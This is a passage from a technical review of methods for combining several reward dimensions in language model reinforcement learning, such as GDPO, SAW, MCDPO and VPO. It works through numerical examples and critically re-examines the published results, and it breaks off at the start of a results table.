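Liu and colleagues also consider three outputs scored on two checks. The first two outputs pass only the first check and the third passes only the second, so every total is 1 and adding the rewards before normalizing them gives no signal. With equal weights, GDPO also gives every output an advantage of zero, although they say its advantages would be non-zero. The first check contributes +0.58, +0.58 and −1.15, and the second contributes the opposite, so the two cancel.

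GDPO can break such ties when there are more checks. Suppose two of four outputs pass only check A, one passes only check B and one passes only check C. Adding the rewards before normalizing again gives all four outputs an advantage of zero. GDPO gives about −0.13 to the two outputs that passed A and +0.13 to the other two, because it gives more credit for passing a check that fewer outputs pass. The advantages are more varied, but they favor outputs that passed a rarer check, and a check's rarity may have nothing to do with what people value.

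Another way to separate totals of 1 and 2 is to stop dividing by the standard deviation. In the two-output example, this gives ±0.5 and ±1.0. Liu and colleagues tried it on a tool-calling task, where the model had to call outside software in a fixed format. The trained models never produced the correct format, and on average they were slightly less accurate than models trained with ordinary GRPO.

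### GDPO's results

The main experiments compared GDPO with GRPO applied to the summed rewards. The tool-calling rewards were for correct calls and correct format. The mathematics rewards were for a correct answer and for staying within 4,000 tokens. Coding added a third reward for programs that ran without errors. The table gives examples from each task. The tool-calling results are averages of five training runs.

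| Task | Measure | Rewards added first | GDPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 1.5B | Accuracy | 30.2% | 32.8% |
| | Correct format | 76.3% | 80.7% |
| Tool calling, Qwen2.5 3B | Accuracy | 39.2% | 40.9% |
| | Correct format | 81.6% | 82.2% |
| AIME mathematics problems, DeepSeek-R1 7B | Accuracy | 50.2% | 53.1% |
| | Over the length limit | 2.1% | 0.2% |
| Taco coding problems, DeepSeek-R1 7B, three rewards | Tests passed | 44.4% | 45.1% |
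| | Programs with errors | 30.0% | 28.0% |
| | Over the length limit | 14.7% | 10.6% |

In mathematics, GDPO reduced overlong answers more consistently than it improved accuracy. Across three models and five benchmarks, models trained with GDPO exceeded the length limit less often in all 15 comparisons. They were more accurate in ten, equally accurate in one and less accurate in four. On AIME, training with either method shortened answers but lowered accuracy. Before training, the 7B model scored 55.4% on AIME, with 86% of its answers over the limit.

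On coding tasks with two rewards, models trained with GDPO passed 1.1 to 3.3 percentage points more tests than models trained with GRPO. With three rewards, the pass rates were about equal, but the GDPO models' programs had fewer errors and fewer of their answers were too long.

These are useful gains, but none of the rewards came from preference labels. A program computed each one by comparing outputs with known answers, running tests or counting tokens. The experiments therefore show that normalising separately can help when separate, reliable rewards already exist, but they didn't test whether splitting a label would produce such rewards.

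### The hidden weights

Per-dimension normalisation also has a cost, which appears when the formula for the advantage is rearranged:

$$A_i = \sum_{k=1}^{K} \frac{w_k}{\sigma_k}\, s_{ik} \;-\; c.$$

The constant $c$ is the same for every output in the group, so for any one prompt, GDPO ranks the outputs by a weighted sum that uses the weights $w_k/\sigma_k$ instead of the weights $w_k$ that the developer chose. Each point on a dimension counts more when scores on that dimension vary less within the group.

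This causes trouble when a dimension's scores vary only because of noise. Suppose four answers are equally clear, but the judge model scores their clarity at 6.9 or 7.1 more or less at random. The answers do differ in accuracy, and the developer weights both dimensions equally.

| | Accuracy | Clarity | Advantage, scores added first | Advantage, normalised separately |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First answer | 9 | 6.9 | +1.32 | +0.34 |
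| Second answer | 7 | 7.1 | +0.50 | +1.45 |
| Third answer | 5 | 6.9 | −0.50 | −1.45 |
| Fourth answer | 3 | 7.1 | −1.32 | −0.34 |

The standard deviation is 2.24 for accuracy and 0.1 for clarity, so normalising each score separately makes a point of clarity count 22 times as much as a point of accuracy. The second answer then gets a larger advantage than the most accurate one, and the least accurate answer gets a larger advantage than the third. Adding the scores before normalising keeps the answers in order of accuracy, because differences of 0.2 in clarity barely affect the totals.

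GDPO's experiments largely avoided this problem. If every output has the correct format, a format check gives them all the same score and contributes nothing. A judge model's scores, however, usually vary a little even when outputs are equally good.

Hidden weights can still matter with programmed rewards. Suppose eight of 16 answers to a mathematics problem are correct, and one of the 16 is too long. The standard deviations are 0.5 for correctness and 0.24 for length, so dividing each reward by its standard deviation makes staying within the length limit count about twice as much as being correct. This may help explain why GDPO's most consistent gain in mathematics was in keeping to the length limit.

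Some rescaling is often necessary. In the tool-calling task, the correctness reward ran from −3 to 3 and the format reward from 0 to 1, so correctness could change their sum by six times as much as format could. But developers can correct for scale without normalising within each group. Go and colleagues' Compositional Preference Models divide each score by its standard deviation across the whole training set. If clarity's standard deviation across all prompts were 2, noise of 0.1 would shrink to 0.05 instead of growing to 1.

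### Normalising a judge model's scores

Ye, Saveris and colleagues (*BalCapRLa*, 2026) tested separate normalisation on scores from judge models, which are closer to what a split label would provide. They trained a model to describe images and rewarded three qualities: correct and useful details, coverage of the details in a reference caption, and good writing.

These scores are continuous, so two outputs seldom have exactly the same total. Ye and colleagues prove that adding the scores before computing advantages still loses information. If the other outputs in the group stay the same, an output's advantage depends only on its total, so a correct but incomplete caption and a complete but less correct one can get the same advantage.

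Whether this is a loss depends on the weights. If they reflect what people want, two captions with the same total are equally good, and training should treat them the same. Separate normalisation would distinguish between them only by changing the weights.

In practice, normalising separately made a large difference. The table shows results for a three-billion-parameter model. DCScore measures whether a caption is correct and complete, and CapArena compares captions by overall preference.

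| Version | DCScore | CapArena | Average length |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 43.3 | −34.0 | 131 |
| Rewards added first | 38.0 | −71.8 | 96 |
| Normalised separately | 52.0 | −12.0 | 203 |

Adding the rewards before normalising them left the model worse than it was before training. This is the strongest result here in favour of separate normalisation, but the hidden weights could still be the cause. All three rewards had equal weights in this test, and the summed version's captions were less than half as long as those from the separately normalised version. Removing the length rule in another test gave a similar result, with a DCScore of 39.0 and an average length of 81. The length rule works through the writing reward, so that reward may have counted for too little in the sum. Repeating the summed version with better weights would show how much of the gap remained.

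### Comparisons with pass/fail rewards

Some of the largest claims about dense rewards come from comparisons with pass/fail rewards. Under GRPO, a pass/fail reward teaches the policy nothing about a prompt when all the outputs pass or all of them fail. If each of $G$ outputs passes independently with probability $p$, this happens with probability

$$p^{G} + (1-p)^{G}.$$

With eight outputs and a pass rate of 10%, 43% of groups give no signal.

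Ahmadi, Masnadi Khiabani and colleagues (2026), in *Improving Heart-Focused Medical Question Answering in LLMs via Variance-Aware Rubric Rewards*, give an extreme example. They trained a model with medical rubrics and sampled six outputs for each prompt. If only outputs with a perfect rubric score had been rewarded, 21 of 6,000 would have received a reward, so at most 21 of the 1,000 groups of six could have provided a training signal. Even an output with 92% of the available points would have received no reward. Graded rewards, which give partial credit, were above zero for 62.2% of the same outputs.

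However, Ahmadi and colleagues got these figures by rescoring existing outputs, not by training a model on the pass/fail reward. The alternatives they did train on were also graded:

| Reward used for training | Accuracy on heart-related questions |
|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 36.2% |
| Criteria scored separately, with fixed weights for each category | 39.6% |
| One overall score from the judge | 41.2% |
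| Graded rubric score with a bonus for perfect answers | 49.8% |
| Graded rubric score with a bonus for longer rubrics | 50.2% |

A single overall score did about as well as separately scored criteria with fixed weights, so splitting the judgment was not enough to produce the improvement. Ahmadi and colleagues credit their best result partly to its bonus for longer rubrics. For a rubric with $n$ criteria and a score of $\hat{s}$ after penalties, the reward is

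$$r = 20\,\hat{s}^{1.2}\left(1 + 0.2\,\frac{\log(1+n)}{\log 26}\right).$$

But all six outputs for a prompt share the same rubric, so the bonus multiplies their rewards by the same number. GRPO then divides by the standard deviation of those rewards, which cancels the multiplier. The improvement must have come from something else, such as the criteria's weights or the penalties for harmful content.

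Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026), in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, did train with a pass/fail reward. At the investment company Vanguard, they trained a small model to rewrite questions so that a search system would find better documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned these explanations into a rubric with four weighted criteria, such as whether a rewrite kept the question's meaning. A judge model scored each criterion, and training used the weighted sum together with an automatic measure of the search results.

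| Reward | Groups with any difference in reward | Answer found in the top three results |
|---|---|---|
| No rewriting | – | 71.9% |
| Rewriting without reinforcement learning | – | 67.9% |
| Pass/fail | 6.5% | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 41.4% | 71.9% |
| Graded search results plus rubric | about 44% | 73.6–74.0% |

The model learned almost nothing from the pass/fail reward. Every rewrite failed in about 18% of groups, so in most of the other groups every rewrite must have passed.

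The graded search reward produced differences in six times as many groups, but the trained model only matched the results of searching with the original question. Adding the rubric raised the share of useful groups by only three points, yet it improved search results by about two points. Bansal and colleagues conclude that a denser signal keeps training going, while the content of the reward determines whether training goes in a useful direction. Their headline gain of up to 6 points is over the pass/fail reward, and the gain over not rewriting the question is 2.1 points.

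Neither study shows that splitting a preference label makes the signal denser, because a reward model fitted to preference labels already gives continuous scores. In the earlier GRPO example, a single overall reward already gave the four outputs different advantages, so there were no ties that splitting the reward could break.

### Accurate rewards that teach slowly

A continuous reward can still be a poor teacher if it barely distinguishes between the outputs a policy is likely to write. Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, prove this using reward variance, which measures how much the reward varies across the policy's own outputs for a prompt:

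$$V = \operatorname{Var}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot\mid x)}\big[r(x,y)\big].$$

They show that the time training needs to raise the expected reward by a fixed amount is at least proportional to $V^{-1/3}$, where $V$ is the reward variance averaged over the training prompts. Cutting $V$ to a thousandth of its value therefore makes this minimum time ten times as long. The result applies to both the reward used in training and the true reward, however accurate the reward model is.

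Accuracy here means ordering pairs of outputs correctly, regardless of how far apart their rewards are. A reward model could rank every output correctly while giving likely outputs rewards of 6.80, 6.81 and 6.82. The updates depend on differences in reward, so they would be tiny, and Razin and colleagues prove that they stay small for a long time. In a simplified setting, they show that training with a perfectly accurate reward model can be arbitrarily slower than training with one that gets almost every pair wrong, if the second model gives one good output a much higher reward than the rest.

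To test this, they used an existing reward model as the true reward and trained five others on its labels. They also built a sixth that ranked outputs perfectly but had low variance. They put all the rewards on the same scale and used each one to train a language model with 2.8 billion parameters. The perfect ranker had a variance of 0.11, while the other five had variances between 0.31 and 0.63 and ranked between 59% and 66% of the policy's own outputs correctly. Training with the perfect ranker raised the true reward significantly more slowly than training with less accurate models. During the first couple of passes through the training prompts, one of the imperfect models worked better than the true reward itself.

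After one pass, the increase in true reward correlated at 0.83 with variance and −0.28 with accuracy on the policy's own outputs. An average of variance and accuracy had the highest correlation, at 0.94. These correlations come from a handful of rewards, including one designed to be accurate but slow, so the exact values mean little. Accuracy still matters, because a reward can vary for the wrong reasons.

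For split rewards, the theorem implies that the number of dimensions matters less than how much their sum varies. If two dimensions have the same variance $v$, weights of one half and a correlation of $\rho$, the variance of the overall reward is

$$V = \frac{v\,(1+\rho)}{2}.$$

With a correlation of 0.8, this is $0.9v$. With a correlation of −0.8, which could happen if more accurate answers are usually longer, it is $0.1v$. The conflict between accuracy and brevity would roughly double the minimum training time. A single reward model that had learned the same weighted sum would have the same problem.

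Splitting could help on some prompts. Razin and colleagues suggest that combining several reward models makes the overall reward less likely to be nearly flat. For example, if every answer to an easy question is accurate, clarity scores could still separate them. But a single reward model could also separate them if it had learned from the labels that people value clarity.

Multiplying every reward by ten would raise the variance a hundredfold without adding any information, so the experiments put the rewards on a common scale. GRPO also rescales the rewards within each group. This makes small differences large enough to learn from, but it enlarges the errors in them by the same factor. The theorem concerns training without this rescaling.

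The theorem also limits what the tests of Compositional Preference Models can show. Those tests used best-of-$n$ selection, which only requires a reward model to rank the best output first. Razin and colleagues prove that a perfectly accurate reward model is always optimal for this task, even if reinforcement learning with it would be very slow.

### Good features of rejected outputs

DPO has no continuous reward, and a label preferring Answer A also trains the policy to avoid Answer B's clarity and brevity. *Multi-dimensional Preference Alignment by Conditioning Reward Itself* describes this as unlearning the good features of the rejected output.

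The paper's method, Multi Reward Conditional DPO (MCDPO), tells the model which output won on each dimension. It describes each pair by a list $\gamma$, whose entries are +1 for a win, 0 for a tie and −1 for a loss. In the target preference probability, each entry multiplies the difference on its dimension:

$$P(y^{+} \text{ preferred to } y^{-} \mid \gamma) = \sigma\Big(\sum_k w_k\,\gamma_k\,\big[s_k(y^{+}) - s_k(y^{-})\big]\Big).$$

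For a label in favour of Answer A, the differences are +4, −4 and −6, and $\gamma$ is (+1, −1, −1). With the accuracy-heavy weights, the ordinary sum is 0.4. With $\gamma$, the terms no longer cancel, and the sum is 4.4. The model learns to write answers like A when the instructions are "win, lose, lose" and answers like B when they are "lose, win, win". After training, a user can ask for a win on every dimension.

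MCDPO was used to train two image generators, Stable Diffusion 1.5 on 18% of a dataset of about a million labelled pairs and the larger SDXL on 3%. The competing methods used the whole dataset. Six automatic scorers compared each trained model's images with the original model's. On the dataset's own test prompts, MCDPO won an average of 81.5% of comparisons with Stable Diffusion 1.5 and 70.7% with SDXL, compared with 66.7% and 64.0% for ordinary DPO.

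A comparison with equal amounts of data suggests that splitting the label does not give a much denser signal. The next table shows results for Stable Diffusion 1.5 when every method used 18% of the data. The last two columns are for scorers that MCDPO did not use in training.

| Method | Average of six scorers | ImageReward | MPS |
|---|---|---|---|
| DPO, random pairs | 66.7% | 62.6% | 68.1% |
| DPO, only pairs without conflicts | 78.7% | 79.2% | 76.6% |
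| MCDPO, random pairs | 81.1% | 82.9% | 76.7% |

Ordinary DPO did as well with 18% of the pairs as with all of them, so MCDPO was not the only method that worked with less data. Removing pairs in which the dimensions disagreed produced 12.0 of the 14.4 points of improvement. MCDPO scored 3.7 points higher than this simpler approach on ImageReward and almost the same on MPS.

MCDPO's advantage over DPO was clearest when training used only the conflicting pairs, with MCDPO averaging 77.0% and DPO 59.0%. This supports the argument that conflicting pairs mislead DPO, and it shows that these pairs become useful once the model is given the winner on each dimension.

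Most of the extra signal comes from four automatic scorers rather than the human label. The scorers supply four of the five dimensions, covering aesthetic quality, match to the prompt and overall quality, and the person's choice is the fifth. Reversing that choice would therefore change only one of the five entries in $\gamma$. The training loss also includes every pair in both orders, with the signs in $\gamma$ reversed the second time. According to the paper, the scorers' accuracy limits how well the method can work.

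## How should the dimensions be weighted?

Separate scores can't train a policy until each one has a weight. A developer can choose the weights, fit them to preference labels, compute them from each prompt, or let them change during training. Some methods try to avoid committing to one set of weights.

### One set of weights for every prompt

Equal weights need no data and are a common default. The Apertus team averaged four scores this way, and GDPO's main experiments counted every reward equally. In the A/B example, equal weights make Answer B the winner by 7.33 to 5.33. To see how much accuracy has to count before A wins, give it a weight of $a$ and divide the rest equally between clarity and brevity. A's lead is then

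$$4a - (4+6)\,\frac{1-a}{2} = 9a - 5,$$

so A wins if accuracy has more than 5/9 of the weight, or about 0.56.

Equal weights are also less neutral than they look, because how much each aspect of quality counts depends on how the list divides quality up. Suppose the developer replaces accuracy with three dimensions (correct facts, correct numbers and correct sources). A scores 9 on each and B scores 5. Accuracy now has three-fifths of the weight, and A wins by 6.8 to 6.4.

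A developer can instead fit one set of weights to all the labels, as Go and colleagues did with logistic regression. The weights then come from evidence instead of a guess, but they average over people who disagree. Suppose half the users have the accuracy-heavy weights and half weight the dimensions equally. About 36% of their labels on this pair favour A. If clarity and brevity again split the remaining weight, the best fit to those labels gives accuracy a weight of about 0.49. B then scores higher than A for every user, although half of them would choose A more often than not. Fitting separate weights for each user, as Decomposed Reward Models do, avoids this problem but requires labels from every user.

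### Weights that depend on the prompt

The same person may also want different things from different prompts. Accuracy matters more in an answer about drug doses than in a limerick.

*Preference Orchestrator* trains a small model to predict weights from the prompt. The training targets are the normalised scores that several reward models give to each output people preferred. If normalising means dividing by the total, a label preferring Answer A gives weights of 9/16, 4/16 and 3/16. This method needs no extra labels, but it ignores the rejected output. If both answers scored 9 for accuracy and the winner was just shorter, accuracy would still get a large weight, even though it couldn't have affected the choice.

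Chen, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Learning What Matters*, use both outputs and many more labels. Their reward model, VL-MDR, judges answers to questions about images on 21 dimensions, such as object counting, geometry and privacy. It works in four steps:

1. Estimate from the question and image how relevant each dimension is.
2. Keep the three most relevant dimensions and ignore the other 18.
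3. Compute a weight for each remaining dimension, again from the question and image alone.
4. Score the answer on those dimensions and add up the weighted scores.

The weights come from a softmax over the selected dimensions:

$$\alpha_k = \frac{m_k\, e^{u_k}}{\sum_j m_j\, e^{u_j}}.$$

Here $m_k$ is 1 if the model selected dimension $k$ and 0 if it didn't, and $u_k$ is the model's raw estimate of the dimension's importance. Selection can matter as much as the estimates. In the A/B example with equal weights, dropping brevity leaves accuracy and clarity with weights of 0.5 each and turns B's 2-point lead into a tie. With the accuracy-heavy weights, dropping brevity raises A's lead from 0.4 to 2.

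VL-MDR needs three kinds of label for every pair of answers: which dimensions are relevant, which answer is better on each of them, and which is better overall. Chen and colleagues took the overall labels from seven existing datasets, some labelled by people and some by AI. They used three large judge models to produce the other two kinds. They then dropped pairs where the judges disagreed with one another or with the original label, leaving 321,000 of 414,000. People whose priorities differ from the judges' therefore have less influence on the weights.

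In the judges' comparisons, all three relevant dimensions agreed with the overall judgment in 64% of the original pairs, so any positive weights would give the same winner for those pairs.

Chen and colleagues tested the parts of the method by training several versions on the same 200,000 pairs. The table shows how often each version picked the better answer on the VL-RewardBench benchmark.

| Version | Accuracy |
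|---|---|
| One overall score | 64.6% |
| 7 broader dimensions, with labels and selection | 67.1% |
| 21 dimensions with selection, but no labels on each dimension | 68.7% |
| 21 dimensions with labels, but no selection | 69.8% |
| Full VL-MDR | 70.8% |

Selecting dimensions for each prompt accounts for only 1.0 of the 6.3 points gained over a single score. Trained on all its data, VL-MDR reached 73.1%, while Skywork-VL, an existing model that gives a single score, reached 73.0%. VL-MDR was more even across categories on that benchmark, but on another it got only 51.2% of safety comparisons right, while a different reward model of the same size got 92.9%. Three of VL-MDR's dimensions concern safety, but any dimension the model doesn't select gets a weight of zero. The results don't show whether failing to select the safety dimensions caused the low score.

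### Weights that change during training

A policy learns some qualities faster than others. It may learn to write shorter answers within a few dozen steps, while its accuracy improves slowly. Fixed weights keep rewarding brevity just as strongly even when shortening answers further would help little.

Lu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Learning to Optimize Multi-Objective Alignment Through Dynamic Reward Weighting*, adjust the weights using gradients. If $J_i$ is the expected reward on objective $i$, its gradient $\nabla J_i$ is the change to the policy's parameters that would raise that reward fastest. They compute each objective's influence,

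$$I_i = \Big\langle \nabla J_i,\ \sum_k \nabla J_k \Big\rangle = \lVert\nabla J_i\rVert^2 + \sum_{k\neq i}\langle \nabla J_i, \nabla J_k\rangle,$$

and then update the weights:

$$w_i \leftarrow \frac{w_i\, e^{\eta I_i/\mu}}{\sum_k w_k\, e^{\eta I_k/\mu}}.$$

The squared length of the gradient is large when the policy can still improve quickly on an objective. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the policy hasn't learned that objective yet. The other terms are positive when improving this objective also helps the other objectives. The constants $\eta$ and $\mu$ control the size of the update.

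Suppose a policy has two parameters, and the gradients are (2, 1) for accuracy, (1, 1) for clarity and (−1, 0) for brevity. They add up to (2, 2), so the influences are 6, 4 and −2. With $\eta/\mu = 0.1$, one update changes equal weights to about 0.44, 0.36 and 0.20. A second update with the same gradients gives 0.53, 0.36 and 0.11. Answer A now scores slightly higher than Answer B, although nobody's preferences have changed.

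Lu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B on mathematics problems with rewards for accuracy, conciseness and clear reasoning. They used the reinforcement learning algorithms GRPO, REINFORCE and RLOO. The table compares their method with the most accurate of three fixed weightings. Each figure is an average over the versions of the policy on the Pareto front.

| Algorithm | Weights | Accuracy | Length in tokens | Clarity |
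|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO | Fixed | 83.6% | 831 | 0.948 |
| | Gradient-based | 83.6% | 650 | 0.980 |
| REINFORCE | Fixed | 76.4% | 1,375 | 0.830 |
| | Gradient-based | 80.2% | 1,202 | 0.868 |
| RLOO | Fixed | 83.0% | 824 | 0.940 |
| | Gradient-based | 82.0% | 701 | 0.980 |

The gradient-based weights mostly produced shorter and clearer answers. But another experiment in the same paper used GRPO with different training settings, and one of its fixed weightings reached 83.7% accuracy and a clarity score of 0.970 with 650 tokens. Better settings may therefore have helped about as much as changing the weights.

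He, Bi and colleagues (2026), in *SAW*, use a much cheaper signal. Their method, Stage-Aware Dynamic Weighting, looks at how much each reward varies across the current training batch. If nearly every output gets the same score on a dimension, the remaining differences may be mostly noise. SAW measures this with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation divided by the mean:

$$\mathrm{CV}_k = \frac{\sigma_k}{\mu_k}, \qquad w_k = \frac{\mathrm{CV}_k}{\sum_j \mathrm{CV}_j}.$$

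Suppose accuracy has a mean of 8 and a standard deviation of 0.8, clarity has a mean of 5 and a standard deviation of 1, and brevity has a mean of 4 and a standard deviation of 1.6. Dividing each standard deviation by its mean gives coefficients of variation of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4. Dividing each coefficient by their sum, 0.7, gives weights of about 0.14, 0.29 and 0.57.

When He and colleagues combined SAW with GDPO, they multiplied each normalised advantage by its SAW weight. The standard deviations then roughly cancel, which reduces GDPO's tendency to enlarge noise. In the earlier example, where random differences in clarity outweighed real differences in accuracy, SAW would put the four answers back in order of accuracy. This works only if clarity scores vary little across the whole batch. If they differ a lot between prompts, SAW won't reduce the weight on clarity, even when the differences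 within one prompt are noise.

SAW's measured gains were small, and each test had only two rewards. On a tool-calling benchmark, SAW raised GRPO's accuracy from 32.6% to 33.5% with a 1.5-billion-parameter model and from 36.3% to 36.4% with a 3-billion-parameter one. On summaries of Reddit posts, it raised the total for quality and conciseness from 18.2 to 18.8 out of 20, as scored by the same judge model that supplied the training rewards. SAW did about as well as gradient-based weighting in these tests and added less than 3% to the time per training step, compared with 159% to 189% for the gradient-based method.

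### Whether changing weights still reflect what people want

Neither the gradients nor the coefficient of variation contains information about what raters value. For a pass/fail reward with a pass rate of $p$, the coefficient is $\sqrt{(1-p)/p}$, so a reward that 10% of outputs earn gets nine times the weight of one that 90% earn. This may be a sensible way to divide training effort, but a quality doesn't become more important to people just because the policy rarely achieves it. A low coefficient also doesn't prove that the policy has mastered a quality, since equally mediocre outputs would produce one too.

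Changing the weights does little harm if the policy can eventually do well on every dimension. When dimensions conflict, the weights used late in training help determine the final compromise. Lu and colleagues found such a conflict with Llama-3.1-8B and Ministral-8B, whose shorter answers were consistently less accurate. Their methods gained little with these models, and they leave which objective should take priority to future work.

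Both papers offer a way to include human priorities. He et al. multiply SAW's weights by fixed ones. With the accuracy-heavy weights and the batch above, the combined weights are about 0.33 for accuracy, 0.22 for clarity and 0.44 for brevity. Brevity therefore counts more than accuracy, even though the person gave accuracy three times as much weight as brevity.

Lu and colleagues have a second method that preserves the ratios between the chosen weights. It multiplies the weighted sum by a factor between 0.5 and 2, which is larger when the latest policy extends the Pareto front. But GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which should cancel a factor that all outputs share. Lu and colleagues report that accuracy rose from 83.2% to 85.0% with one set of weights under GRPO. This rise may therefore be ordinary variation between training runs.

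### When a smaller weight changes little

Even a fixed weight may not have the effect a developer expects. Liu and colleagues trained DeepSeek-R1 7B with the correctness and length rewards from GDPO's mathematics experiments, keeping the weight on correctness at 1 and lowering the weight on length from 1 to 0.75, 0.5 and 0.25. The cuts to 0.75 and 0.5 changed the share of overlong answers on AIME problems by at most 1.3 percentage points, and only the cut to 0.25 clearly relaxed the length limit.

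According to Liu and colleagues, this happens because writing less is much easier than solving harder problems. The policy therefore learns to satisfy the length reward first, which sometimes lowers correctness. In one run, a smaller model reached nearly the full length reward within about 100 steps, while its correctness fell.

Their results also suggest a simpler explanation. On AIME, GRPO training with equal weights lowered the 7B model's accuracy by 5.2 points but cut the share of overlong answers by 83.5 points. With a length weight of $w$, that exchange raises the total reward if

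$$0.835\,w > 0.052, \qquad\text{or}\qquad w > 0.06.$$

This estimate is rough because AIME wasn't the training set, but a weight of 0.25 is about four times the break-even value. The weight may have been working as specified, though the developer would have needed a far smaller one to discourage this exchange.

Liu and colleagues' remedy is to pay the easy reward only when the hard one reaches a threshold $t$:

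$$\tilde{r}_{\text{easy}} = \begin{cases} r_{\text{easy}} & \text{if } r_{\text{hard}} \ge t,\\ 0 & \text{otherwise.}\end{cases}$$

For mathematics, an answer earns the length reward only if it is also correct. With equal weights, the totals are:

| Answer | Ordinary sum | Conditioned length reward |
|---|---|---|
| Correct and short | 2 | 2 |
| Correct but too long | 1 | 1 |
| Wrong but short | 1 | 0 |
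| Wrong and too long | 0 | 0 |

The ordinary sum treats a short wrong answer as equal to a long correct one, and the conditioned reward doesn't. This helped GDPO more than GRPO:

| Training | AIME correct | AIME too long | AMC correct | AMC too long |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GRPO, ordinary reward | 50.2% | 2.1% | 83.8% | 0.6% |
| GRPO, conditioned reward | 53.3% | 29.2% | 82.9% | 8.6% |
| GDPO, ordinary reward | 53.1% | 0.2% | 84.0% | 0.3% |
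| GDPO, conditioned reward | 57.7% | 12.3% | 85.9% | 3.8% |

With GDPO, the conditioned reward improved accuracy on three of five benchmarks, left it unchanged on one and slightly reduced it on the other. Lowering the length weight from 1 to 0.25 also had a more predictable effect, making overlong answers steadily more common.

The developer still sets a priority by choosing the threshold, which determines how accurate an answer must be before its other qualities count. If Answers A and B earned points for clarity and brevity only with an accuracy score of at least 7, A would win under both the accuracy-heavy and the equal weights. With a threshold of 5, B would qualify for those points and win again under equal weights.

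### Comparisons that need no weights

A weighted sum can also fail to select a balanced output, whatever the weights. Suppose three answers have accuracy and brevity scores of (10, 0), (0, 10) and (4, 4). No answer beats another on both dimensions. But with any nonnegative weights that sum to 1, the balanced answer scores 4 and at least one of the others scores 5 or more. A person who finds a score of 0 unacceptable would still choose the balanced answer.

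One way to avoid weights is to use only comparisons on which the dimensions agree. An output Pareto-dominates another if it is at least as good on every dimension and better on at least one. Neither A nor B dominates the other, but an answer scoring 9, 5 and 3 would dominate A, which scores 9, 4 and 3.

Xu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *GPDPO*, add such comparisons to ordinary training. They build on GD²PO, a method that leaves an output out of the policy update if its advantage is positive on one dimension and negative on another. Among the outputs left out, 87% to 88% still had a clear dominance relation with at least one other output in the group. GPDPO recovers these pairs and adds a loss for each one:

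$$\ell = -\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[u(y^{+}) - u(y^{-})]\big).$$

Here $y^{+}$ dominates $y^{-}$, and $u(y)$ is the average change in the log-probability of the tokens in $y$ since the policy generated $y$. The loss makes $y^{+}$ more likely relative to $y^{-}$.

Xu and colleagues compared dominance pairs with pairs ordered by total reward. On 597 tool-calling questions, a Qwen3-1.7B policy got 65.0% right when trained with dominance pairs, 61.8% with the total-reward pairs, and 62.5% with GD²PO alone. This supports leaving out pairs on which the dimensions disagree, but the two versions differed by 19 questions, and each was trained only once.

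The main part of GPDPO's training loss still weights each reward equally, so the method doesn't remove weights entirely. Dominance also becomes rare as dimensions are added. If scores were independent and never tied, one of two outputs would dominate the other with probability $2^{1-K}$. That is 50% for two dimensions, 25% for three and about 0.01% for the 14 dimensions in a Compositional Preference Model. Correlated scores would make dominance more common, but we can't learn how to trade accuracy against brevity from pairs in which one output dominates the other.

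### One policy for each reward

Liang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Don't Mix Rewards, Mix Policies*, train a separate policy for each reward and combine their outputs. Their method, PRISM, also trains one negative policy to imitate outputs that fail on any dimension. At each step, every policy gives each possible next token a raw score, called a logit. PRISM combines them as

$$z = \sum_k \alpha_k z_k^{+} - \gamma z^{-}, \qquad \sum_k \alpha_k - \gamma = 1,$$

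where $z_k^{+}$ comes from the policy for reward $k$ and $z^{-}$ from the negative policy. Suppose only two tokens are possible and there is no negative policy. If an accuracy policy gives the first token a probability of 0.8 and a brevity policy gives it 0.3, weights of 0.6 and 0.4 produce a combined probability of 0.62.

The policies share one language model, and each has its own learned prefix. A developer can change the dimension weights after training, but running the policies together takes several times as much computation as running one.

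PRISM still requires someone to choose the weights. In Liang and colleagues' derivation, combining perfectly trained policies gives the same result as training one policy on the weighted sum of rewards, apart from the penalty for failures. Only that penalty could therefore make PRISM favour the balanced answer in the earlier example. Its main potential advantages are easier training and the freedom to change the weights later.

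On the science benchmark GPQA, a 1.5-billion-parameter DeepSeek model gave answers that were both correct and properly formatted 28.4% of the time when trained with PRISM and 6.3% when trained with GRPO on summed rewards. Most of the gain came from better formatting, since accuracy was 33.0% with PRISM and 29.5% with GRPO. With Qwen2.5-3B, the shares of correct and properly formatted answers were 28.6% for PRISM and 27.5% for GRPO. The paper also reports that PRISM leads GDPO by 8.0 points overall with Qwen2.5-1.5B, but one of the averages used to calculate that lead doesn't match its components. Recalculating the average reduces the lead to 2.6 points.

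An ablation on tool calling gives more direct evidence for keeping the policies separate. Replacing them with one shared positive policy lowered accuracy from 36.2% to 34.4%. But GDPO, which trains one policy on combined advantages, reached 36.4% on the same measure.

### Training with many weightings

A user could also set the weights in the prompt. *Which Preferences to Train On?* (2026) describes MAESTRO, which adds a line before the user's question requesting, for example, 60% accuracy, 20% clarity and 20% brevity. It trains one policy on the weighted sum of the rewards, using the weights in that line, so a user can change them without retraining.

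A policy that receives the weights as an input may learn to ignore them. In *Vector Policy Optimization*, Bahlous-Boldi, Puri and colleagues (2026) trained one such policy on a maze task. It performed the same whether it received the weights used for evaluation or random ones.

Their own method, Vector Policy Optimization (VPO), trains a policy to write several answers that suit different weightings. The policy writes a set $S$ of three answers in sequence, so it can make each one different from those before it. The set's reward is the score of its best answer, averaged over random weights:

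$$R(S) = \mathbb{E}_{w}\Big[\max_{y\in S}\ \sum_k w_k s_k(x,y)\Big].$$

If every possible weighting is equally likely, two copies of Answer B earn 7.33 and two copies of Answer A earn 5.33. A set containing both earns 7.60, because A is better for a fifth of the weightings. VPO therefore rewards the policy for writing an answer like A even though B is better on average. It gives no extra reward for the balanced answer in the accuracy-and-brevity example, because that answer never has the highest weighted sum.

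The table compares VPO with other training methods on the maze task and on MuSiQue, a reading task that requires combining facts from several paragraphs. Each figure is the score of the best of 3 or 30 attempts, calculated with the same fixed weights for every method.

| Training | MuSiQue, best of 3 | MuSiQue, best of 30 | Maze, best of 3 | Maze, best of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
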